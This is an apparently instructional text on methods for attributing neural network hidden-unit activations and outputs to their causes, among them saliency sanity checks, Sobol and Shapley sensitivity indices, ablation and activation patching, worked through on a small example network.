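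A simple way to score each input's contribution to a hidden unit's activation is to multiply the derivative for that input by the input's value. For h1 at (1, 0.5), x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0.5, which add up to the activation of 1.5. Montavon and colleagues show that the scores always add up to the activation in networks that use max(0, z) and have no added constants. Most networks do have constants, and then the sum can be wrong. If h1 were max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), its activation would be 0.5, but the scores would still add up to 1.5. The method also treats zero as the absence of an input, so a black pixel always scores zero, even for a unit that detects black cats. When a unit is off, all the scores are zero, so they don't show what is keeping it off.

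Averaging derivatives along a path can explain this. The best-known version is integrated gradients, which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, define for an input x and a baseline b that stands for the absence of information:

score of xi = (xi − bi) × the average derivative with respect to xi on the straight line from b to x

At the input (−1, 0.5), h1 is off. With the baseline (0, 0.5), the derivative with respect to x1 is 1 for the first half of the line from baseline to input and 0 for the rest, so it averages 0.5. The score of x1 is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5, which equals the change in h1 from the baseline to the input. So x1 keeps the unit off. With the baseline (0, 0), however, h1 is off all along the line and both scores are zero, so the answer depends on the chosen baseline. The method also needs a backward pass at many points along the line, some of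 which may be unrealistic, such as a half-darkened photograph.

The last option is to make a finite change instead of taking a derivative, such as replacing x1 with 0 and recording the new activation. This measures a real effect, including the jump from 0 to 0.5 that the derivative missed. But every change takes a separate run. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, also point out that the measurement depends on the change chosen and that the altered input may be implausible. Changing one factor at a time can also miss joint effects. At (−0.5, −0.5), raising either factor alone to 0.5 leaves h1 at 0, but raising both increases it to 1.

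### Randomizing the weights

For image networks, researchers usually display such scores as a saliency map, an image that highlights the high-scoring pixels. A saliency map can look convincing for the wrong reasons. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard tool that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained network.

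Their test destroys what the network has learned and checks whether the map changes. They replaced the weights of an image classifier with random numbers one block at a time, starting next to the output and working down through 17 blocks. At each step they computed a new map for the same image and measured its similarity to the original in several ways, including the rank correlation between the pixels' scores, with and without their signs. They ran the same test on smaller networks that classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. In a separate test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorize, and compared the maps with those of normally trained networks.

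Plain derivatives changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero at each unit during the backward pass, hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomized. It produces cleaner pictures than plain derivatives, but on this evidence the pictures depend little on the network's training.

Integrated gradients and multiplying the derivatives by the input both gave mixed results. When the map's values kept their signs, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Without signs, the correlation stayed high and the outline of the bird in the test image remained visible. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports the same on another network, where the bird showed up no matter which layer was random. The bird remains because these methods multiply the derivatives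 by the image. On a black background the product is zero whatever the derivatives are, so even random derivatives produce a picture of the bird, which a person could easily mistake for an explanation. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports the division between methods, since all those that left the ordinary rule for derivatives unmodified were sensitive to the random weights.

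Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, dispute how much the test shows, arguing that its outcome depends on the task. If an image contains a single digit on an empty background, a good map highlights the digit, and a map from a random network may well do the same. They therefore built images from pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one determined the correct label. Both plain derivatives and guided backpropagation highlighted only the relevant photograph for the trained network, but highlighted both photographs for a random one. Their evidence is a set of example maps that they judged by eye, but it indicates that guided backpropagation depends at least partly on the weights.

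Binder and colleagues object to using the test to rank maps. Maps of pure noise would get an excellent score because they don't resemble each other, and plain derivatives in deep networks are noisy. The test also randomizes the top layers first, which leaves the lower layers intact. If those lower layers ignore the grass in a photograph, no change above them can make the grass affect the output, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, the outputs before and after randomizing one layer were strongly correlated.

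They also tested the maps on 1,000 images by blurring the 30 regions that each map scored highest and measuring how far the classifier's score fell. Guided backpropagation did clearly better than plain derivatives, derivatives multiplied by the input, or integrated gradients. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because guided backpropagation may simply highlight the outlines of objects, and blurring those would lower almost any classifier's score. Binder and colleagues conclude that randomization can show whether a map depends on the weights at all, but can't rank the maps that do.

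In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the noise by averaging each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image. Plain derivatives then did worse, as expected, but the gap in similarity between the best and worst methods only shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Either noise explains only a small part of the original differences, or averaging left much of the noise in place. In a second test that doesn't rely on similarity, none of ten methods was consistently the best.

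Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new kind of image classifier and takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. The test doesn't support that conclusion, because a map of noise would also pass.

For a hidden unit, randomization has to start with the unit's own incoming weights or the layers below it. The weights above a unit don't affect its activation, so replacing them leaves its Jacobian unchanged. Plain derivatives pass this test easily, because whenever h1 is on, its derivatives are its incoming weights and change automatically when the weights do.

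The same control is more demanding for methods that find and describe hidden units. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to trained language models of many sizes and to versions of them with random weights. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well on automated tests of interpretability as features from the trained models. A high-scoring feature might therefore reflect patterns in the text that would show up in almost any network, so Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing with a random model.

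## Which inputs account for a hidden unit's variation across a whole range of cases?

Explaining why a unit's activation differs from one input to the next requires varying the factors over their whole range, as global methods do. These methods apply to hidden units without modification. Each forward pass computes every activation in the network, so the same runs can be used to analyze every unit.

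### Morris screening

The simplest global method, which the statistician Max Morris published in 1991, moves one factor at a time by a large step. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, describe how it works. The analyst divides each factor's range into a few evenly spaced levels, picks a random starting point on this grid and runs the network. Then the analyst moves one factor by a fixed step, runs the network again, and computes the factor's elementary effect:

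elementary effect = (activation after the step − activation before it) / step

Each factor keeps its new value while the next one moves, until every factor has moved once. With d factors this takes d + 1 runs, so R starting points take R(d + 1) runs.

Suppose each input of the example network has levels −1, 0 and 1, and the step is 1. At the starting point (−1, 1), h1 is 0. Raising x1 to 0 raises h1 to 1, so the elementary effect of x1 is 1. Lowering x2 from 1 to 0 then returns h1 to 0, a change of −1 for a step of −1, so the elementary effect of x2 is also 1. Across all starting points on this grid, x1 can take six upward steps. Three leave h1 unchanged and three raise it by 1, so the elementary effects of x1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

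Analysts interpret the mean and standard deviation of the effects much as they do for derivatives, so a large standard deviation could again come from either a curved response or the influence of other factors. They now usually average the absolute values of the effects so that positive and negative effects don't cancel out.

With ten starting points, an image network with 3,072 color values would need 30,730 runs, which is manageable. However, the coarse grid can miss activity between its levels. A unit that is active only when x1 is between −0.6 and −0.4 would be off at every level in the example, so its elementary effects would all be zero.

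### Dividing up the variance

Sobol's method assigns each factor a share of the activation's variance. It assumes that the factors are independent, and it starts by splitting the activation into parts:

h1 = f0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + f12(x1, x2)

The constant f0 is the average activation, 1/3. The term f1 is the average of h1 over x2 for a fixed x1, minus f0. That average is (1 + x1)²/4, so f1(x1) = (1 + x1)²/4 − 1/3, and f2 has the same form in x2. The interaction f12 is what remains after subtracting f0, f1 and f2 from the activation. At the input (1, 0.5), f0, f1, f2 and f12 are about 0.33, 0.67, 0.23 and 0.27, which add up to the activation of 1.5.

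When the factors are independent, the parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the activation:

Var(h1) = V1 + V2 + V12

The average of h1² is 1/3, so Var(h1) = 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9. The average of ((1 + x1)²/4)² is 1/5, so V1 = 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45, and V2 is the same. This leaves V12 = 10/45 − 8/45 = 2/45.

For a unit h and a factor xi, the two Sobol indices are

first-order index = Var(E[h | xi]) / Var(h)

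total index = E[Var(h | all factors except xi)] / Var(h)

Here E[h | xi] is the average activation at a fixed value of xi, and the second formula averages the variance that remains when every factor except xi is fixed. For h1, the first-order index of each factor is (4/45) / (2/9) = 0.4. The interaction accounts for the remaining fraction of the variance, 0.2. A total index includes every interaction that involves the factor, so x1 and x2 each have a total index of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

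The first-order index suits factor prioritization because it is the share of the variance that learning the factor's value removes on average. For a particular value, the variance can grow. If x1 is −1, h1 is certainly 0, but if x1 is 1, then h1 = 1 + x2, whose variance is 1/3, up from 2/9. The total index suits factor fixing because it also includes the factor's interactions.

The interaction in h1 arises because x1 matters only when x2 is high enough. At x2 = −1, the unit stays off for every value of x1, whereas at x2 = 1, any change in x1 changes h1 by the same amount. The earlier unit that is active when two switches match is an extreme case, since both of its first-order indices are 0 and both of its total indices are 1.

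First-order indices add up to at most 1, while total indices add up to at least 1 because every factor in an interaction gets full credit for it. The total indices of h1 add up to 1.2. In *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022) use this sum, called the mean dimension, to measure how many factors typically act together. A unit whose factors act separately has a mean dimension of 1. Hahn and colleagues cite experiments by Owen and Hoyt in which the mean dimension of a network's output was far below its number of inputs under all 13 input distributions tested. This suggests that most of the variation came from single factors and small groups.

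### Estimating the indices

For most units, nobody can work out these averages by hand. The standard estimator, called pick-freeze, runs the network on pairs of random inputs, A and B. For each factor xi, the analyst also builds a third input, C, which is a copy of A with the value of xi taken from B. The estimates are averages over many pairs:

first-order index ≈ average of h(B) × (h(C) − h(A)) / Var(h)

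total index ≈ average of (h(A) − h(C))² / (2 × Var(h))

The first formula works because B and C have only xi in common, so any tendency for their activations to be high together must come from xi. The second works because A and C differ only in xi.

If A = (1, 0.5) and B = (−0.2, 0.1), h1 is 1.5 at A. Replacing x1 with B's value gives C = (−0.2, 0.5) and lowers h1 to 0.3, while replacing x2 instead gives C = (1, 0.1) and lowers h1 to 1.1. In the second formula, this pair contributes 1.2² / (2 × 2/9) = 3.24 to the average for x1 and 0.36 to the average for x2. Over many pairs, both averages approach 0.6.

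Each pair takes d + 2 runs, one for A, one for B and one for each of the d copies, so N pairs take N(d + 2) runs. A thousand pairs would take 4,000 runs for the example network and 3,074,000 for an image network with 3,072 color values. Treating a group of factors as one, such as all the pixels in a region, reduces the number of runs in proportion.

Hahn and colleagues take the replacement values from other examples in the dataset, so they don't need to specify a distribution. They tested this on a network trained to imitate a three-factor formula with a known mean dimension of 1.24, and their estimates averaged 1.241.

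### A bound from derivatives

Derivatives can show that a total index is small without any pick-freeze runs. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, state the inequality as

total index of xi ≤ C × E[(∂h/∂xi)²] / Var(h)

The expectation is the mean squared derivative over the input distribution. C, the Poincaré constant, depends only on the distribution of xi. If xi is uniform over a range of length L, C is L²/π².

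A function that averages zero over an interval can't be far from zero unless it is steep somewhere. Poincaré's inequality makes this exact: the function's mean square is at most a constant C times the mean square of its slope. Roustant and colleagues apply the inequality to the parts of the decomposition that involve xi, holding the other factors fixed, and then average over those factors.

In the example network, each input's range has length 2, so C = 4/π² ≈ 0.41. The root mean square of ∂h1/∂x1 was about 0.71, so its mean square is 0.5. The bound is 0.41 × 0.5 / (2/9) ≈ 0.91, which is above the true total index of 0.6. Kucherenko and Iooss give a second bound, which puts less weight on derivatives near the ends of the range and is 0.75 for h1.

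Neither bound is close enough to the total index to replace it, but analysts mostly use the bounds to discard factors. If a bound is below a threshold such as 5%, so is the total index. According to Kucherenko and Iooss, computing all the derivatives takes at most four to six times as much work as computing the function itself. For one unit and 1,000 inputs, that is equivalent to at most 6,000 runs, compared with about three million for pick-freeze on the same image network. The advantage shrinks with more units, since each needs its own backward passes.

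A large bound, however, doesn't show that a factor is important. Kucherenko and Iooss warn that in highly non-linear models, derivatives can rank factors very differently from total indices. The bound also fails when a factor's range has gaps, because the activation can change across a gap without affecting the derivatives on either side. Tokens are discrete, with no values between them, so the bound doesn't apply to replacing one token with another.

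### Shapley effects

Sobol indices do not specify how to divide an interaction among the factors involved. Shapley effects divide it so that the shares add up to exactly 1. A factor's Shapley effect is the share of explained variance it adds when the factors are learned one after another, averaged over all possible orders.

If the analyst learns x1 first, x1 explains 0.4 of the variance of h1 and x2 adds the remaining 0.6. In the other order, x2 explains 0.4 and x1 adds 0.6. Averaging over the two orders gives each factor a Shapley effect of 0.5. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) gives the general rule that, for independent factors, the variance from each interaction is split equally among the factors in it, so a factor's Shapley effect lies between its first-order and total indices.

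The Shapley effect is therefore a compromise between the first-order and total indices. In the earlier product w × z, where z is −1 or 1, suppose w is uniform between 0 and 2. The first-order index of w is 0, because measuring w would remove none of the variance on average. Its total index is 0.25, because a quarter of the variance involves w. Its Shapley effect is 0.125, which is halfway between these shares and equal to neither.

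Shapley effects also take a lot of computation. Ten factors have 1,023 possible combinations, and the number roughly doubles with each added factor, so analysts usually sample a few hundred random orderings of the factors. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss, 2017) shows that a fast statistical approximation can replace the model when each run is slow. Forward passes through a network are usually fast enough that this approximation is unnecessary.

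### What dependence does to the shares

The main reason to use Shapley effects is that factors can depend on each other. In the earlier dataset where x1 always equals x2, h1 = max(0, 2x1), so either factor alone determines the activation. Both first-order indices are therefore 1, and both total indices are 0 because each factor adds nothing once the other is known. The first-order indices exceed the total indices, and neither set divides the variance into shares.

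The parts of the decomposition become correlated in such cases, so their variances no longer add up. Statisticians have generalized the decomposition to dependent factors, but Owen and Prieur raise two objections. The generalized version doesn't exist for many distributions, including correlated normal distributions and data in which some combinations of values never occur. It can also give a factor negative importance, which would rank it below a factor that the model ignores. Shapley effects have neither problem, and they still add up to 1. In the dataset above, each factor gets 0.5.

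But an input that the unit doesn't use can still have a positive Shapley effect. The earlier third input, x3, is 1 when x1 is positive and 0 otherwise, and its weights are zero. For h1, the Shapley effects of x1, x2 and x3 are 0.31, 0.53 and 0.17. All of x3's share would otherwise go to x1, because x3 carries some of the same information as x1 and the analyst learns x3 before x1 in half of the orders.

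One remedy is *proportional marginal effects*, from *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022). Like Shapley effects, they average over the orders, but they use total indices to weight the orders unequally, so that a factor whose total index is zero gets a share of zero. In the example, x1 and x2 get 0.5 each and x3 gets zero, as if x3 didn't exist. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) compares the two measures on the output x1 + x2 + 0.001x3, where x1 and x3 have a correlation of 0.9. The Shapley effect of x3 is about 0.2, while its proportional marginal effect is 0.0000005. The paper also proposes screening out the inactive factors first, which leaves far fewer combinations to compute.

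With a network, the analyst can instead change x3 and see whether h1 changes. Hahn and colleagues' estimator does this by swapping in a value from another example without regard to the other factors. They point out that under dependence the result is no longer the total index, but it is still zero only for factors that the function doesn't use. Because such swaps create unrealistic inputs, for images they change to factors that are uncorrelated in the data. Principal component analysis rewrites each image as a sum of fixed patterns, and an extra layer in front of the trained network converts the strengths of these patterns back into pixels. The network's predictions stay the same, but the analyst now varies the strength of a pattern instead of a pixel. Hahn and colleagues acknowledge that uncorrelated patterns can still depend on one another in other ways.

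### Image transformations as factors

The analyst can avoid most of these difficulties by choosing factors that can be set independently. In *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025) used transformations of the whole image as factors and computed Sobol indices and Shapley effects for hidden units. They studied the networks AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, which sort photographs into 1,000 classes.

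The study used two sets of image transformations. The first consisted of erasing a rectangle, sharpening, shifting the image so that whatever leaves one edge reappears at the opposite one, converting to grayscale, and blurring. The second consisted of changing the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue (each a separate factor), flipping left to right, rotating by up to 10 degrees, and blurring a small ellipse. Each set also included three other factors: the class of the photograph, whether it came from the training or validation data, and the order of the transformations. The order matters because shifting an image and then erasing a rectangle gives a different picture from erasing first. In total, the first set had eight factors and the second had ten.

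Kharyuk and colleagues used activations at several layers, from near the input to the final layer, as the outputs of their analysis. They computed sensitivity indices separately for every position in a channel, which gave each channel a map of where it was sensitive to a given factor. The analysis covered 205,672 activations in AlexNet, 553,448 in ResNet18 and 1,539,560 in VGG11.

The study used two sampling schemes. The first, for the Sobol indices, applied every transformation in a set in random order, with independent random settings. This took between 2.4 and 2.9 million runs per set for AlexNet and ResNet18, and a quarter as many for VGG11. An image that has gone through every transformation may no longer look like a photograph, so the second scheme gave each transformation a random switch that could turn it off. A transformation's settings then depend on its switch, which rules out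 the ordinary decomposition, so the study computed Shapley effects instead, with between 0.5 and 5.2 million runs. The two measures therefore describe different collections of images, and a disagreement between them could come from either the measure or the images.

The clearest finding is that the first-order index of the photograph's class rises toward the output, while the transformations account for less of the variance. One would expect this of a classifier that learns to ignore lighting and position. However, the indices are shares of the unit's variance, so a transformation's share can fall simply because the class adds more variance, even if the transformation changes the unit's activation as much as before.

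Some deep units remained sensitive to simple transformations, and sensitivity sometimes increased with depth. One channel in a late layer of AlexNet varied with grayscale conversion and saturation, and one in a late layer of ResNet18 varied with shifting and local blur. The units with the highest indices for a transformation were not generally those with the highest variance, so a transformation can account for a large share of a unit's variance even when that variance is small.

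The effect on activations also differed from the effect on accuracy. Flipping the image lowered AlexNet's accuracy only from 56.3% to 56.2% but produced structured patterns of sensitivity in the hidden units. Changing the hue strongly affected both, lowering accuracy to 33.9%.

The order of the transformations had low first-order indices but high total indices, so Kharyuk and colleagues conclude that it acts through interactions. A simpler explanation may be noise from the choice of photograph. Their factors include the photograph's class but not which of the hundreds of photographs in that class was used. If every run drew a new photograph from the class, the photograph's effect on the activation would act as noise. Cho and Joseph note that noise makes unadjusted total indices positive even for factors that have no effect.

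### Testing the indices by masking

To test whether their indices matched real sensitivity, Kharyuk and colleagues masked activations in the networks' convolutional layers. They multiplied the activations by the sensitivity map for one factor or by one minus that map, or they multiplied only the most sensitive activations by 0, 0.5 or 1.5. For each mask, they measured accuracy on the original images and on images altered by one transformation. Then, across the masks for a given factor, they calculated how closely the two sets of accuracies agreed in rank.

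Agreement was expected to be weakest when the mask matched the transformation, for example when grayscale images were tested with a mask built from the grayscale map. With Shapley effects and first-order indices, this broadly held for blurring, grayscale, erasing and hue, though not in every network. Masks built from total indices mostly did not show this pattern. The color adjustments were hard to tell apart, and agreement for flipping was almost perfect with every mask.

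This evidence is weak. It assumes that a match should lower the correlation, and the comparison has no random or shuffled masks to show the effect of arbitrary damage. The masking options give only 17 masks per factor, so each correlation is computed from only a few accuracies. Kharyuk and colleagues also say that overall accuracy averages away too much, especially for ResNet18, which was the most robust to the damage.

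A second test used the final layer, where each unit stands for a class. For each transformation, the researchers listed the five classes with the highest sensitivity indices and checked whether masking the earlier layers pushed the network's top five predictions toward those classes. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of classes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The best result was for erasing in AlexNet, where the most sensitive classes were screen, television, monitor, lighter and pedestal. The overlap rose from 0.07 to 0.14 as the mask narrowed from the top half of activations to the top tenth. A link to screens is plausible because erasing leaves a filled rectangle in the picture.

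Most of the other overlaps were near chance, which for two random lists of five classes out of 1,000 is an average Jaccard index of about 0.003. When the masks came from first-order indices and amplified the most sensitive activations, only six of the 36 combinations of network and transformation ever exceeded 0.01. The sensitivity indices used to make the lists could also be tiny. Even for the "screen" unit, erasing alone accounted for only 6% of the variance. In VGG11, the "cliff dwelling" unit ranked first for contrast, saturation, hue, flipping and local blur, with indices between 0.12 and 0.21. Those transformations have little in common, so an estimation error that affected the whole unit seems at least as likely as five separate sensitivities.

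In a final experiment, Kharyuk and colleagues cut AlexNet and ResNet18 into segments and fed the color channels of the images directly into each segment. Factors that had similar effects in the intact network often had similar effects in the isolated segments, and the similarity extended over more layers in ResNet18, probably because of its skip connections.

### Estimating thousands of indices

Eight or ten factors is few for a network. In *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025) estimated indices for up to 174,128 factors, using a network's weights as the factors and its performance as the output. Some energy-saving chips store each weight as an electrical conductance, which the hardware can set only approximately. Portone and colleagues wanted to find the weights for which these errors affect performance most.

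Their estimator needs no special pairs of inputs, only a collection of ordinary runs. For each factor, the analyst sorts the runs into bins according to the factor's value and computes the variance of the output within each bin:

first-order index ≈ 1 − (average variance within the bins) / (overall variance)

The analyst can sort the same runs again for each factor, so adding factors doesn't require more runs. But the bins have to be narrow. With only two bins for x1, one for negative and one for positive values, the estimate for h1 would be 0.28 instead of 0.4, because x1 still varies a good deal within each bin. Ten equal bins would give 0.395. Narrower bins contain fewer runs, however, which makes the estimates noisier.

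A related estimator does without bins. The analyst sorts the runs by the factor's value and multiplies each run's activation by that of the next run in the list. Neighbors in the list have almost the same value of this factor and unrelated values of the others, so if their activations are similar, this factor is the reason. *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026), a paper on such rank-based methods, gives the formula as

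first-order index ≈ (average product of neighboring activations − squared average activation) / variance

*A Martingale Approach To Fluctuations of Rank Estimators in Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) proves that the estimate converges to the true index as the number of runs grows.

With thousands of factors, noise becomes the main problem. In a test with 1,000 factors and 1,000 runs, the positive estimates added up to 4.37, although the true indices added up to only 0.35. Portone and colleagues gauge the noise level from the negative estimates, since no true index is negative, and discard every index below four times that level. This threshold is cautious, and in the same test the indices it kept added up to 0.18 with 1,000 runs and 0.29 with 100,000.

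The method was applied to two simulated chips. The first ran a small network that detects bright events in satellite images. Estimating indices for all 10,696 weights from 50,000 runs took about 66 seconds on a laptop once the runs were complete, and 209 weights passed the threshold. The ten largest indices added up to 0.52. The second network classified small color photographs and had 174,128 weights. Ten thousand runs took about 13 gigabytes of memory, so the program processed them in batches and kept only the running statistics for each bin. After 750,000 runs, 1,205 weights passed, with a combined index of 0.28. Pick-freeze with 1,000 pairs would have required 174 million runs.

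The same calculation would work with a hidden unit's activation as the output. The number of runs would be easily feasible for the 3,072 color values of a small image. But the method gives only first-order indices, so both switches in the matching unit would fall below the threshold. Portone and colleagues attribute much of the missing variance in the second network to interactions, and say total indices would need far more samples.

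Dependence between inputs is the more serious obstacle for photographs, because their color values are correlated, whereas each weight on the simulated chip gets its own random error. Sorting existing photographs by one color value therefore measures selectivity. For h1, this method would give x3 an index of 0.28, even though h1 doesn't use x3. The index matches the one x1 gets with two bins, because x3 divides the inputs into the same two bins.

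## What does changing a hidden unit do to the output?

To study how hidden units affect the output, the analyst treats their activations as the factors. In the example network, y = h1 − h2, so the derivative of y is 1 with respect to h1 and −1 with respect to h2 at every input. Derivatives describe the effect of small changes, but researchers usually also want to know what would happen if a unit were removed or took the value it has on another input.

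### Relevance and pruning

Some of the early interest was practical, because removing unneeded units makes a network smaller and easier to understand. A unit's outgoing weights are an obvious guide to its importance, but they can mislead. The effects of several large weights can cancel out, the units that receive them may be saturated, and a constant could replace a unit whose activation hardly varies. Mozer and Smolensky (1988), in *Skeletonization*, therefore define a unit's relevance by the network's error on its training examples:

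relevance = error without the unit − error with the unit

Measuring this directly takes a full pass through the training examples for every unit. To avoid that, Mozer and Smolensky multiply each unit's activation by a coefficient α, which is 1 in the normal network and 0 when the unit is gone. They then take the derivative of the error E at α = 1:

estimated relevance = −∂E/∂α

A single backward pass gives this estimate for all units. The estimate assumes that the error changes at a constant rate from α = 1 to α = 0.

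That assumption fails badly for the usual squared error. Suppose the example network's output at (1, 0.5) is exactly right. Multiplying h1 by α makes the output 1.5α − 0.5, so the squared error is (1.5 − 1.5α)². Its derivative at α = 1 is zero, although removing h1 raises the error from 0 to 2.25. The absolute error is |1.5 − 1.5α|, and its slope just below α = 1 gives a relevance of 1.5, which matches the increase in absolute error when h1 is removed.

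Mozer and Smolensky trained their networks with the squared error but measured relevance with the absolute error. In one test, the output had to be on when inputs A and B were both on (the rule) or when all four inputs were off (the exception). One hidden unit learned the rule and another learned the exception. Over 100 training runs, the average relevance was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With the squared error, relevance was 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit, which put them in the wrong order.

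The pruning method removes the least relevant unit, retrains the network, estimates relevance again and repeats. It also works on input units. In one task, a network had to tell eastbound trains from westbound ones using seven features, and either of two pairs of features was enough to do so. Pruning five inputs left one of those pairs in all 100 runs, whereas random removal would do so 9.5% of the time.

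One experiment on hidden units used a task in which two inputs select which of four others the network should copy. Networks that started with four hidden units failed to learn it in 17% of runs, while networks that started with eight and were pruned to four never failed. On random input-output pairs, pruning cut the failure rate from 17% to 8.3%, although it did worse on one of the ten training sets. Both comparisons show that starting with spare units helps, but they don't show that the relevance scores identified the right units to remove, because random pruning with retraining might also have worked.

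### Ablation and activation patching

In ablation, the analyst replaces a unit's activation h on an input x by a fixed value a, such as zero or the unit's average, and records how the output changes:

effect = y(x, with h set to a) − y(x)

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, call this (with the opposite sign) the unit's indirect effect, a term from the statistical study of how causes act through intermediate steps. Measuring it takes one forward pass per unit for each input, in addition to the ordinary run. At (1, 0.5), setting h1 to 0 changes y from 1 to −0.5, and setting h1 to its mean of 1/3 changes y from 1 to −1/6.

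Activation patching takes the replacement from a run on a different input, x′:

effect = y(x, with h set to h(x′)) − y(x)

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the procedure with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The analyst first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The analyst then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one activation with the saved value, and records how the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" change. Repeating this for every unit shows which ones respond differently to the two landmarks in a way that affects the scores.

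Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so patching does not detect units that respond only to the language or the type of question. Ablation would also detect those units. To find the units that respond to the language, an analyst could instead take the saved activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt.

For the example network, let x be (1, 0.5) and x′ be (0, 0.5). On x′, h1 is 0.5 and h2 is 0. Patching the x′ value of h1 into the run on x changes y from 1 to 0, and patching h2 instead changes y from 1 to 1.5.

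The computation needed to test every hidden unit grows quickly with the size of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, processes a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Testing each activation would take a separate forward pass for every pair of prompts in the study.

### Choosing the replacement value

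The effect of changing h1 at (1, 0.5) depends entirely on the replacement:

| Replacement for h1 | Value | New output | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Mean | 1/3 | −1/6 | −7/6 |
| Value at (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Value at (1, 0.8) | 1.8 | 1.3 | +0.3 |

Replacing a unit's activation with zero makes sense if the unit is normally off, such as h1, which is 0 on half of all inputs. But for most components of a language model, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. A unit with the logistic function never outputs zero. Replacing the activation with its mean is better for measuring how much the network relies on information about how this input differs from a typical one. Replacing it with its value on a chosen second input helps find which units carry a particular difference between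 the two inputs.

The main objection to all these methods is that the replaced activations may never occur naturally. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, repeats an example in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their mean is the center of the circle, a state the network never enters. Patching uses values that each occur on some input, but their combination can still be impossible. In the last row of the table, h1 is 1.8 while h2 stays at 0.5. When both units are on, h1 + h2 equals 2 × x1, so these values would require x1 to be 1.15, which is outside its range.

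Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. It can delete information about the input, which is the effect the analyst wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The network then treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

One way to minimize spoofing is to replace the activation with the constant that changes the network's outputs least on average, using gradient descent to search for it. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage, measured as the average change in the outputs. A randomly drawn replacement, for instance, does the average damage of the constants it is drawn from, which can't be less than the damage done by the best constant.

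In the example network, the average squared change in y is 1/3 when h1 is set to zero, 4/9 when it takes its value from a random other input, and 2/9 when it is set to its mean, which is also the best constant here. The gaps were much wider in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, setting it to the best constant did 11% as much damage as setting it to zero, 33% as much as setting it to its mean, and 18% as much as using its value from a random other input.

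Li and Janson conclude that spoofing accounts for most of what the older methods measure. Their method is well suited to finding which units a network doesn't need. It is less informative about what a unit does on a particular input, because it replaces the unit's activation with the constant that does the least harm to the network's performance.

The choice of replacement value matters even more when the analyst replaces nearly every component. Researchers often test a circuit, a small set of components thought to perform a task, by keeping only those components and replacing all the others. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), 33% of a model's predictions survived this test when the other components were set to zero, but only 3% did when they were given values from other inputs. The paper explains that zeroing the rest of the model also removes the components that counteract the prediction.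 The example network has the same problem at (1, 0.5), where keeping h1 and zeroing h2 raises the output from 1 to 1.5. Zeroing can therefore make a circuit seem to perform the task on its own.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching uses derivatives to estimate the effects of all possible patches at once. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, multiplies the difference between a unit's two activations by the derivative of the output with respect to that unit:

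estimated effect = (h(x′) − h(x)) × ∂y/∂h, with the derivative taken at x

If a hidden unit's activation h is replaced with zero, the first-order estimate of the change in the output y is −h × ∂y/∂h. Mozer and Smolensky used the same calculation with the error in place of the output.

Attribution patching takes one forward pass on each of the two inputs and one backward pass, however many units there are. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, which move information between tokens. Nanda calculates that patching each head separately at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as much computation as four forward passes, so it is about 30,000 times faster.

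The estimate is exact for the example network because y is a weighted sum of h1 and h2. If a later layer squared y, the estimate could be wrong. Patching h1 from 1.5 to 0.5 at the input (1, 0.5) moves y from 1 to 0, so the squared output would fall by 1. The derivative of the squared output with respect to h1 is 2 before the patch, so the estimate would be a fall of 2.

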